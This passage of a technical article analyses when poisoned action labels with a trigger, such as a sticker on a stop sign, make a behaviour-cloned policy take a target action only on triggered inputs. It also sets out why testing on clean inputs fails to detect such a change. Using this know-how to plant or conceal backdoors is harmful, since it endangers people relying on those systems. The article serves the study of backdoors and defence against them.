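# When poisoned action labels change a learned policy only on triggered inputs: the theoretical conditions

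## What it means for a policy to change only on triggered inputs

A driving policy is a rule that takes a camera image and returns an action, such as accelerating, braking or turning left. A learning algorithm often fits this rule to recordings of human drivers. Suppose someone edits a few frames in which the driver brakes at a stop sign, adding a small yellow sticker to the sign and changing the recorded action from "brake" to "accelerate". Training on the edited recordings can produce a policy that accelerates at stop signs with the sticker but otherwise drives normally.

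Security researchers call the hidden response a "backdoor", the sticker its "trigger", and the data editing "poisoning". Poisoning can have outcomes other than the one in the example. A handful of edited frames may not change the policy at all, or may make it accelerate at stop signs without stickers, which anyone who test-drives the car will notice. Proving which outcome occurs requires a definition of "normally everywhere except", and the literature has several that differ considerably in strength.

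### Policies, demonstrations and decision processes

Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ on input $s$. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on demonstrations, that is, on recorded pairs of an input and the action the demonstrator took. That recorded action is the input's action label. In the form that *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives, following work by Pomerleau in 1991, the learner looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

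$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded pairs. In words: make the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average. The search runs over a policy class fixed in advance, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets it up. All linear policies form one such class, all networks of a given shape another.

This treats the policy as a classifier with states as inputs and actions as labels, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Theorems about poisoned classifiers therefore apply to a cloned policy's individual decisions. They are not enough to predict what happens over a whole drive, because each action affects the next input.

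For that one needs a Markov decision process, $M = (S, A, R, T, \gamma)$. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $T$ for the next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value of a policy from a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

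$$V^M_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high value by trying actions and collecting rewards, with no demonstrator to copy.

### The trigger and the poisoning rate

The trigger function $\delta$ adds the mark, so $\delta(s)$ is input $s$ with the sticker on it. An input drawn from the task's ordinary distribution is a clean input, and $\delta(s)$ is a triggered input. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, overwrite a 3×3 patch of pixels in the upper left corner of a game screen. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, add one fixed vector to every input, which makes the mathematics tractable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, use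 a pair of reading glasses in front of a face recognition camera. The mark can be visible, but Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, require that it leave the correct answer unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does.

The poisoned examples pair triggered inputs with a target action $a^+$, here "accelerate". Their share of the training data is the poisoning rate. In the model of Wang and colleagues, chance selects each training example for poisoning with probability $\rho$, so the learner draws its data from the mixture

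$$\mu^{\text{poi}} = (1-\rho)\,\mu^{\text{clean}} + \rho\,\mu^{\text{triggered}}.$$

Reinforcement learning papers use $\beta$ for the corresponding share of time steps. The rates in experiments can be very small. Chen and colleagues added about 50 poisoned examples to some 600,000, less than a hundredth of a percent, and the trained model then classified more than 90 percent of triggered faces as the person they had chosen.

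### Attack success

The first half of the condition concerns triggered inputs. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, measure attack success as the probability that the poisoned policy $\pi^+$ gives to the target action, averaged over states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\right].$$

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, no policy takes exactly the target action, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) instead uses the expected distance between the target and the action taken.

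The raw share of inputs on which a policy returns the target action can overstate an attack's effect. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, cloned a policy for a car-racing game with "gas" as the target action. In their comparison run without a patch, the policy returned "gas" on 30.8 percent of the test frames, because gas is often the correct action. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, avoid this problem by counting only inputs whose correct label differs from the target.

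A high attack success rate doesn't show that a policy has changed only on triggered inputs. If the target action is to accelerate, a policy that accelerates on every input scores 100 percent. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, therefore bounds both how often the target output fails to appear on triggered inputs and how often it appears on other inputs. These two error rates still miss some changes on clean inputs. For example, a policy that turns left where it should turn right on clean inputs makes neither kind of error if neither turn is the target.

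### Three strengths of clean preservation

The second half of the condition, clean preservation, is that on clean inputs the poisoned policy should match the policy the learner would have produced without poison. "Match" has at least three meanings in the literature.

**The same action on every clean input.** Manoj and Blum use this version when they define how much unrelated behaviour a class of classifiers can store alongside the correct one. They require

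$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the altered classifier, $D$ the clean distribution and $h^*$ the correct classifier. (Their reference is the correct answer, which coincides with the unpoisoned result only if clean learning would have succeeded.) Probability one still leaves room for disagreement on inputs that the clean distribution never produces. Triggered inputs have to live in that room. If an ordinary input can carry the mark by accident, the two halves of the condition contradict each other there. The name for how little the clean and triggered distributions overlap is separation, and the first experimenters already took care of it: Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, checked that the corner where they placed their bright pixels was dark in every unmarked image.

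Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's average error, on both clean and triggered inputs, is at most a constant multiple of the error a model trained on clean data would have on clean inputs. The constant stays fixed as the training set grows, so a poisoned model with three times the ordinary error at every sample size still qualifies. Two policies with the same error rate can also make mistakes on different inputs, so if each is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, they can disagree on 4 percent.

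Average accuracy can also hide a large change in one class. In one of the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the trigger was a picture of a bomb and the target class was "speed limit". Average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0 to 87.1 percent. Most of the loss was in the target class, where accuracy on clean images fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent.

**Equal value in the task.** Reinforcement learning mostly uses this version. Rathbun and colleagues, in *SleeperNets*, ask the attacker to minimise

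$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\left|V^M_{\pi^+}(s) - V^M_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right],$$

where $M$ is the original task and $\pi$ an unpoisoned policy. There is a decent reason to compare values here. A task may have many equally good policies, and the training algorithm is itself random, so two unpoisoned runs can already produce different actions.

Two policies can have equal value and still choose different actions. Suppose a car is at a fork where both roads reach the destination in one further step, and arriving gives a reward of 1. The unpoisoned policy goes left and the poisoned one goes right. Both policies have value $\gamma$ at the fork and 1 on either road, so the difference above is exactly zero, yet they act differently every time the car reaches the fork. Equal value does not imply small average disagreement either, because the unpoisoned route consists of the fork and the left-hand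 road, and the policies differ in one of those two decisions. If the right-hand road runs past a school and the reward function does not take schools into account, the measure of stealth does not account for them either.

Kiourti and colleagues use an even weaker measure, the difference in total expected reward. Suppose a car drives one of two tracks with equal chance. The unpoisoned policy earns 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and the poisoned policy does the reverse. Both have an expected reward of one half, so the difference is zero, although the poisoned policy fails on the first track, which the unpoisoned policy handles. Averaging the absolute differences over the two starting states gives 1 instead.

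Two policies with identical action probabilities in every clean state produce the same distribution of episodes in $M$, so they have the same value. Small average error guarantees much less, because a rare mistake, such as steering off a bridge, can ruin the whole drive. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that the most relevant notion of stealth depends on the application. In a theorem, "the policy is unchanged on clean inputs" may therefore mean identical action probabilities, small average error or equal value, and proving equal value reveals little about individual actions.

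### What the attacker edits

In the opening example, the attacker changes both the image and the action label. This is the standard form of the attack, and its weakness is that the wrong labels can make the poisoned examples easier to detect. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, then ranked all 50,000 by how badly they fitted a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

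Clean-label poisoning avoids wrong labels, which can give an attack away. The attacker adds the mark to examples that already carry the target label and leaves the label unchanged. The plain version of this does poorly on image classifiers. Even when Tsipras and colleagues marked 25 percent of the target class's images, attack success passed 50 percent for only one class. The learner gains little from the mark because the rest of the image already indicates the label. They got the attack to work only by first distorting the images until the real content was hard to classify. In the racing game of Kalra and colleagues, the plain version worked with marks on 5 percent of the "gas" frames, or 2.3 percent of all the data. One likely reason is that a frame of open road often doesn't settle whether the action should be gas or no action, so the mark adds information that the rest of the image lacks.

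An attacker with more access can plant a backdoor without changing the training data. The attacker in *BadNets* may also change the learning rate or set the network's weights by hand. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that no efficient procedure that only queries it will find even one input on which it differs from the original. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist. In another of the paper's constructions, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

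Such guarantees do not transfer to poisoned labels. Kaneko proves that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is a learning algorithm for that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could rerun the procedure and recover the rule, but defenders rarely have labelled examples of triggered inputs.

### From BadNets to formal theory

Poisoning attacks are older than backdoors. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Early attacks of that sort made a model worse overall, which shows up in ordinary performance figures. *BadNets* introduced attacks that change a model's output only on triggered inputs in 2017, using image classifiers. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their network labelled the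 photograph a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

*TrojDRL* applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2019. On Atari games, the attack required poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 percent. Manoj and Blum began the formal theory in 2021 with work on classifiers. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues gave the first formal analysis of the standard reward-changing attacks on reinforcement learning. Experiments have since moved on to robots that follow written instructions. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), poisoning 1 percent of the demonstrations was enough to make a robot carry out an entire movement chosen by the attacker when a physical trigger object was in view.

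### Why testing does not settle the matter

If clean preservation holds exactly, test results on clean inputs have the same distribution for the poisoned and unpoisoned policies, so no statistic computed from them can tell the two apart, however large the test. Under the weaker forms, a tester may find errors, but at a rate that an unpoisoned policy might also show. Manoj and Blum point out that training accuracy doesn't help either, because the learned model fits the corrupted examples along with the rest. The racing policies scored 839 on average with the red patch in the training data and 841 without it, yet the patch triggered "gas" on 96 percent of marked frames.

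One could test triggered inputs instead if one knew the trigger, but even a 3×3 patch in 24-bit colour can take about $10^{65}$ forms, not counting its position in the image. Search methods are far more efficient than trying every possibility, but they rely on assumptions, such as that the trigger is small. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some assumption is unavoidable, because without one a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. In their example, pasting a tennis ball into a picture often makes a standard, unpoisoned image classifier answer "tennis ball".

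A theorem instead derives the policy's behaviour on triggered and untriggered inputs from stated properties of the data and the learner, so nobody has to guess the trigger. Its usefulness depends on how many real learners have those properties. The simplest case to analyse is a learner that can represent any policy.

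## Behaviour cloning by an unrestricted learner, from one decision to a whole episode

A learner that can represent any policy never has to give up accuracy on one input to gain it on another. It can therefore fit every poisoned example and still fit the clean examples as well as before, as long as the two groups share no inputs. The calculations that make this precise need only the definition of behaviour cloning and are not taken from a published paper.

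### A table of states

Take a driving game with so few states that the policy can be a table with one row per state. Write $n(s,a)$ for the number of recordings in which the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s)$ for the number of recordings of $s$ in total. Behaviour cloning then maximises

$$\sum_s \sum_a n(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Each row of the table enters only its own term of the outer sum, so the learner can choose the rows one at a time. The best choice for a row is the observed frequency of each action:

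$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}.$$

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the same formula for the tabular case and assigns equal probability to all actions in states with no recordings.

Suppose the recordings show a certain stop sign 40 times, with braking in 38 cases and no action in 2. The cloned policy brakes there with probability 0.95. An attacker now adds five examples in which the sign carries the sticker and the label is "accelerate". If no clean recording shows this sign with the sticker, the five examples fill an empty row, and the policy accelerates at the stickered sign with probability 1. The row for the plain sign still gives braking a probability of 0.95. All other rows also stay exactly the same, and would do so even with five million poisoned examples.

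This requires the attacker to add examples, because editing existing frames removes them from the clean rows. Turning five of the 38 braking frames into poisoned ones leaves 33 brakes out of 35, or 0.943. That change is small, but if a state appears in only one recording, editing that recording empties the row. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the error of tabular cloning in terms of the missing mass, the probability of the states that never appear in the demonstrations. Editing frames can only increase the missing mass.

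The exact result is limited because the tabular policy accelerates only in the states that the attacker poisoned. If the sticker is on a sign at another junction, the policy looks up an empty row and picks each of, say, five actions with probability 0.2. Camera images rarely repeat, so a table of images would be useless to both the attacker and the driver. Real backdoors depend on generalisation from the poisoned frames to similar ones, and this generalisation could also change the policy's behaviour on clean frames.

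### Unlimited data

One way to set generalisation aside without a table is to assume unlimited data, so that every kind of clean or triggered input appears in training as often as its probability dictates. Let $p(s)$ be the density of clean inputs, $q(s)$ the density of triggered inputs and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's policy. At poisoning rate $\rho$, the joint density of input and label in the training data is

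$$(1-\rho)\,p(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s) + \rho\,q(s)\,\mathbf 1[a = a^+],$$

where $\mathbf 1[a=a^+]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. Dividing by the total density of $s$ gives the distribution of labels that the learner meets at that input:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = (1-w)\,\pi_E(a \mid s) + w\,\mathbf 1[a=a^+], \qquad w(s) = \frac{\rho\,q(s)}{(1-\rho)\,p(s)+\rho\,q(s)}.$$

This is also the policy the learner ends up with. At a fixed input, the expected log-probability of the label equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi^+$ to the learner's policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so an unrestricted learner maximizes the expected log-probability by reproducing $\pi^+$ at every input that occurs in training.

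The weight $w$ is the probability that an example with input $s$ is poisoned. Where $q$ is zero, $w$ is zero and the policy matches the demonstrator's. Where $p$ is zero and $q$ is not, $w$ is one and the policy always takes the target action. So if clean and triggered inputs never coincide, any poisoning rate above zero makes the policy always take the target action on triggered inputs without changing it on clean ones.

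The converse nearly holds as well. The total variation distance between two action distributions is the smallest probability with which draws from them can differ, and between $\pi^+$ and $\pi_E$ it is

$$w(s)\,\bigl(1-\pi_E(a^+ \mid s)\bigr).$$

This is zero at an input that is both clean and triggered only if the demonstrator already takes the target action there every time. Otherwise, preserving the policy exactly on clean inputs requires clean and triggered inputs to be completely separate.

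### Preservation is cheap on average

Without separation the average change on clean inputs is still small. The distance above is at most $w(s)$, and the denominator of $w$ is at least $(1-\rho)p(s)$, so

$$\int p(s)\,w(s)\,ds \;\le\; \int p(s)\,\frac{\rho\,q(s)}{(1-\rho)\,p(s)}\,ds \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The trigger has dropped out. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the poisoned policy differs from the demonstrator on at most about 1 percent of clean decisions, whether the mark is a rare sticker or something as common as a cloud. (A little more care gives exactly $\rho$ as the bound. The fraction $pq/((1-\rho)p+\rho q)$ is a weighted harmonic mean of $p$ and $q$, hence no larger than their arithmetic mean with the same weights, which integrates to 1.)

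Attack success is where the choice of trigger matters. It requires $w$ to be close to 1 on triggered inputs, which means that $(1-\rho)p$ must be small compared with $\rho q$ there. Suppose the mark turns up naturally in a share $c$ of clean inputs, and that the inputs that carry it by nature look just like the attacker's. Then $p = cq$ on marked inputs and

$$w = \frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\,c+\rho}.$$

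At $\rho = 1\%$, with a demonstrator who always brakes on marked inputs and "accelerate" as the target, the values are as follows.

| Share of clean inputs with the mark | $w$ on marked inputs | Average change on clean inputs | Most probable action on marked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | accelerate |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.00091 | accelerate |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0050 | accelerate, barely |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.0092 | brake |

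A more common mark hurts the attacker because attack success falls and the damage on clean inputs grows. For 95 percent success at this poisoning rate, the mark can appear in no more than about one clean input in 1,900. Lower poisoning rates require rarer marks. At the rate Chen and colleagues used against face recognition, the attack would succeed 50 percent of the time against an unrestricted learner only if fewer than one clean input in 12,000 carried the mark.

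Rathbun and colleagues, who study reinforcement learning, assume in their proofs that triggered states never occur in the clean task, but say that attacks can still succeed in practice if such states are "sufficiently rare". For cloning, the formula quantifies this condition by comparing how often triggered states occur in the clean task with $\rho/(1-\rho)$.

The average change does not show which inputs are affected. In the second row of the table, it is less than one decision in a thousand, but all of the change occurs on clean inputs that happen to carry the mark, where the policy accelerates 91 percent of the time. The average would therefore understate the risk to a driver in a town where someone has put yellow stickers on the stop signs.

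The formula does not give a rate for finite data, where the rate depends on how far apart the two input distributions are, and it does not account for restricted policy classes, which may be unable to represent $\pi^+$. It also fits clean-label poisoning badly. If the demonstrator in Kalra and colleagues' racing game never presses gas in a sharp bend, a marked frame of a sharp bend appears in neither the clean nor the poisoned data, so both densities are zero and $w$ is undefined. The patch still worked on nearly all test frames, so the network must have generalised from other marked frames.

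### The majority threshold

Many deployed policies don't draw an action at random but take the most probable one. That turns the smooth weight $w$ into a switch. If the demonstrator always takes some other action at $s$, the target action wins exactly when $w > 1/2$, which is to say when

$$\rho\,q(s) > (1-\rho)\,p(s),$$

or in plain words when poisoned examples of that input outnumber clean ones. The third row of the table lies just above the threshold, because $w$ there is 0.5025.

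A demonstrator who hesitates makes the attack easier. In general the target action wins when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} > \max_{a \ne a^+}\pi_E(a \mid s) - \pi_E(a^+ \mid s).$$

If the demonstrator coasts 50 percent of the time on some stretch of road and accelerates 30 percent, the gap on the right is 0.2 and a weight above one sixth is enough. No poison is needed where the demonstrator already prefers the target action.

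Taking the most probable action also makes clean preservation all-or-nothing. With the mark in 10 percent of clean inputs, the policy that samples its actions errs on 0.92 percent of clean decisions, while the one that takes the most probable action makes no errors and the attack fails completely. With the mark in 0.1 percent of clean inputs, the policy that takes the most probable action accelerates on every clean input that carries the mark. The overall bound still holds for a demonstrator with one fixed action per input. On inputs where the poisoned action is the most probable, $p$ is less than $\rho q/(1-\rho)$, so these inputs make up at most $\rho/(1-\rho)$ of the clean distribution.

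A similar threshold appears in work on honest mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner who sees only a noisy demonstrator, $(1-\eta)\pi^* + \eta\nu$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy to be copied, $\nu$ the noise and $\eta$ its share. This is the mixture formula with the same weight in every state and no trigger. Their learner can ask for fresh labels in the states it visits, but knows neither $\eta$ nor $\nu$. If $\pi^*$ has one fixed action per state, the noise level is at most $\alpha$ and no single action receives more than a share $m$ of the noise, they prove that the learner can recover $\pi^*$ provided that

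$$\alpha\,(1+m) < 1.$$

If every bad label names the same wrong action, $m=1$ and the condition is $\alpha < 1/2$, which is again the majority threshold. If the bad labels are spread evenly over four wrong actions, $m=1/4$ and the learner can tolerate any noise rate below 80 percent. An attacker with one target action therefore uses bad labels most efficiently, because they all count towards the same wrong action.

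### From one decision to an episode

So far the inputs have come from a fixed distribution. In an episode, the policy's actions help determine the next input, and a small rate of disagreement has many chances to affect what follows.

Let an episode last $H$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability per step that the poisoned and unpoisoned policies take different actions, measured on the states that the unpoisoned policy visits. With unlimited clean data the unpoisoned policy is $\pi_E$ itself, so $\varepsilon$ is the average clean change from the table. Run the two policies side by side from the same start, with shared random numbers so that they differ only as often as they must. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state, and it is a state that the unpoisoned policy visits. The chance that the first disagreement falls on step $h$ is therefore at most the chance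 of disagreement at that step on the unpoisoned policy's states. Adding up the steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{the policies ever diverge}) \le H\varepsilon.$$

They earn the same rewards unless they diverge, in which case their totals can differ by at most $H$ if each reward lies between 0 and 1. The gap in expected return is thus at most $H \cdot H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$.

If the mark appears in 0.1 percent of clean inputs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00091. Over 200 steps, the chance of divergence is then at most 0.18, and the return gap is at most 36 out of a possible 200. If the mark appears in 1 percent of clean inputs, $H\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. The bound is zero at every episode length only when clean and triggered inputs are completely separated.

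These figures are worst cases, and the bound on divergence is loosest when the mark stays in view. If every naturally marked sign stays on camera for 20 consecutive frames, an episode in the 0.1 percent case has 0.2 marked frames on average but only a 1 percent chance of containing a marked sign. The policies therefore diverge in at most 1 percent of episodes.

The factor $H^2$ is well known in imitation theory. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a regret bound that grows quadratically with the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound for a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's states. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most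 $H^2\varepsilon$. They also report an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth is quadratic. The learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, so an error persists until another error cancels it. With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.00091$ on correct inputs and 200 steps, his formula gives about 16 expected mistakes, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives 0.18.

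Most driving errors are less permanent. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$ if one wrong action costs at most $u$ once the demonstrator takes over. At $u=2$ the bound falls from 36 to 0.36. But in this theorem, $\varepsilon$ is measured on the states that the learned policy visits, including those it reaches by mistake, which are rare in recordings of a competent driver. DAgger, the algorithm in the same paper, therefore runs the learned policy and has the demonstrator label the states it reaches.

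*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* removes a factor of $H$ in many cases. Its central quantity is the probability that two policies differ at least once in an episode. The return gap is at most $R$ times this probability, where $R$ is the range of the total reward, and the probability is the same whichever of the two policies is driving. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, the bound for the poisoned car therefore drops from 36 to 0.18. For a demonstrator with one fixed action per state and a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator's policy, cloning from $n$ episodes then has a return gap of at most

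$$8R\,\frac{\log(40\,|\Pi|)}{n}$$

with probability 95 percent. $H$ does not appear explicitly. For a table with 1,000 states and five actions, 130,000 episodes guarantee a gap of 0.1 when $R=1$, whether an episode lasts 20 steps or 2,000. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's policy produced all the data, though, and poisoning violates exactly that. More data reduces the ordinary estimation error but leaves $w$ where it is, provided that the attacker keeps the poisoning rate constant.

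### Continuous actions

The analysis so far counts how often two policies disagree, which makes sense for "brake" and "accelerate" but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers functions on the unit interval that change no faster than their input. From $n$ noiseless samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of such a function, but in the paper's worst case the probability that it returns exactly the right value is zero. Two policies trained on slightly different data will typically also differ slightly on almost every input. When they do, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the argument from $H\varepsilon$ fails.

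It is tempting to replace "differs" by "differs by more than a hair" and carry on. Their main theorem shows why that can fail. They construct a family of control problems in which everything looks benign: the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially. Some algorithm achieves an error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the demonstrator's states. But any algorithm that returns a smooth policy, possibly with noise that does not depend on the state, has on some problem in the family an execution error of at least a constant times

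$$\min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy may change and bend. Over 200 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000.

The proof uses pairs of worlds with different dynamics, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps the system stable in its own world but would destabilise it in the other, and the learner cannot determine from the recordings which world it is in. Any smooth policy it fits to them will amplify small errors in one of the two worlds.

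The theorem compares a learner with its demonstrator, not a poisoned learner with an unpoisoned one. Still, it undermines any proof that infers a nearly unchanged clean drive from small changes in steering angle on clean inputs, unless the proof adds an assumption about the system. One sufficient assumption is that the learned policy itself keeps the system stable. For example, if the effect of a disturbance is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, with a leading constant of 1, and the policy's output changes no faster than its input, then a bound by Simchowitz and colleagues limits the extra cost to 30 times the summed per-step error. They also show that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations spread out enough around the usual path.

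Similar practical remedies exist in robotics. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023), the policy chooses low-level controllers that pull the robot back towards the intended path, which gives a bound on the chance of straying that grows only polynomially with the stability constants. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations collected with deliberate exploration.

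### After the triggered action

The bounds for clean episodes work because the first disagreement always happens in a familiar state, and they assume the worst case for everything after it. In a triggered episode, the poisoning is meant to cause the disagreement, so only the worst-case assumption is left.

After accelerating past the stickered stop sign, the car is in the middle of the junction at speed. No demonstrator reached this state, so $p$ is zero, and the camera no longer sees the sticker, so $q$ is zero as well. Such inputs contribute nothing to the training objective, so an unrestricted learner can assign them any action and still be optimal. A poisoned and an unpoisoned policy can therefore agree on every clean input but act differently in the junction, without contradicting the mixture formula. A neural network's action there depends on how it generalises, which no theorem about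 individual familiar inputs covers.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that in ordinary cloning, low imitation error does not guarantee success in execution, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy encounters. Label poisoning is a particularly bad case because the attacker changes the recorded action but not the frames that follow. If a car braked and the attacker changes the label from "brake" to "accelerate", the next frame still shows a stationary car. The altered data therefore contain the target action but none of its consequences.

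To control more than one step, an attacker has to include the later states in the poisoned data as well. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the poisoned demonstrations include the target movement itself, so the robot has examples to follow once the movement starts. An attacker can also get more limited control over several steps when a policy outputs a chunk of actions at once, another form that *Physical AI* describes. The mixture formula applies to these policies with the chunk in place of the action, so a single triggered input can determine several consecutive steps.

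The harm from a triggered action depends on when it occurs. Kalra and colleagues tested a poisoned racing policy with 100 triggered frames. When the red patch appeared at random moments, the mean reward fell from 833 to 795. When they instead put the same patch on 100 frames where the policy gave an action other than gas a probability close to 1, the mean reward was −4,732, with a standard error of about 1,200. Pressing gas on a straight road does little harm, but in a bend it can put the car on the grass, where the demonstrations don't help. An attack success rate of 96 percent is compatible with either outcome.

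### Theorems on corrupted demonstrations

A non-exhaustive search found no published theorem on behaviour cloning with a trigger and altered action labels, though one may exist. There are theorems about bad demonstrations in general.

The nearest result is in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022). An adversary can replace both the states and the actions in any fixed fraction of the recorded pairs below one half, so it could add stickers and change labels. The theorem covers a modified learner rather than ordinary cloning. This learner splits the data at random into batches, computes the average loss on each, and uses the median of these averages instead of the overall mean. The batches are small enough that at most a third of them can contain corrupted pairs. At 1 percent corruption, for example, each batch holds at most 33 pairs. The corrupted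 batches therefore can't shift the median arbitrarily far.

For a finite policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy, and with $N$ recorded pairs, they prove that with high probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\left[\,\bigl\|\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)-\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\bigr\|_{TV}^2\,\right] = O\!\left(\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}+\tau\right).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, the average is over the demonstrator's states, and $\tau$ is the final value of the training objective. Part of $\tau$ is of the order of the corrupted fraction and does not vanish with more data, and the rest reflects imperfect optimisation. A second theorem bounds the loss in value by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the square root of the same expression. This bound is loose. At 1 percent corruption and $\gamma=0.9$, with the hidden constant set to 1 and unlimited data, it allows a loss of 10, the largest value any policy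 can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Their experiments with simulated walking robots show what happens without a trigger. They altered only the actions, in up to 20 percent of 60,000 recorded state-action pairs. Ordinary cloning performed drastically worse, while the median-based learner stayed close to the demonstrator. Corrupted and clean inputs have the same distribution in this setting, so $w$ in the mixture formula equals the corruption rate at every input, and the damage is spread over every step. A rare trigger would concentrate the same number of bad labels on inputs that clean episodes seldom or never visit.

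Sriraman and colleagues prove a harsher result for noise in every state. When the learner has only recorded episodes, the number it needs can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if it knows the noise exactly. At 5 percent noise and 200 steps, that is a factor of nearly 30,000. But in their model the noisy demonstrator carries out the wrong actions, so only about one episode in 30,000 is free of them. Their lower bound therefore does not transfer to label poisoning, where the labels are edited afterwards and the recorded states are still those the real demonstrator visited.

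The guarantee of Liu and colleagues also doesn't rule out a backdoor. It averages over the demonstrator's states, so triggered inputs have zero weight if they never occur among those states. A policy that accelerated at every stickered stop sign but copied the demonstrator everywhere else would satisfy both theorems, although a median-based learner may well discard the poisoned examples in practice.

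## Room in the policy class for a second behaviour

An unrestricted learner can always represent the policy an attacker wants, but a linear policy often can't, because moving its decision boundary to fit the triggered inputs may also change its actions on clean ones. Manoj and Blum measure a class's room for the attacker's extra behaviour by its memorization capacity, and their theorems relate this quantity to whether a backdoor attack can succeed.

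### The setting

There are two labels, say "brake" and "accelerate". Some classifier $h^*$ in the class $\mathcal H$ labels every input correctly, and each label is correct for at least 2 percent of clean inputs. The learner returns a classifier from $\mathcal H$ that makes as few mistakes as possible on the training data, a rule known as empirical risk minimisation. The results hold for any algorithm that achieves this minimum.

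The attacker knows $h^*$ and the clean distribution $D$, and chooses a target label $a^+$ and a trigger function $\delta$. Applying the trigger to a clean input must leave its correct label unchanged with probability one. For a linear classifier $h^*(x)=\operatorname{sign}(w^*\cdot x)$, the attacker can add any fixed vector that is orthogonal to $w^*$ or shorter than the margin, the smallest distance from a clean input to the decision boundary. The attacker then draws $m$ random clean inputs whose correct label is not $a^+$, applies the trigger to them and labels them $a^+$.

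For the attack to succeed, some classifier in $\mathcal H$ must fit the clean and poisoned examples without a single mistake. In addition, however many clean examples there are, the learned classifier $\hat h$ must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat h(\delta(x))=a^+ \;\middle|\; h^*(x)\neq a^+\right]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

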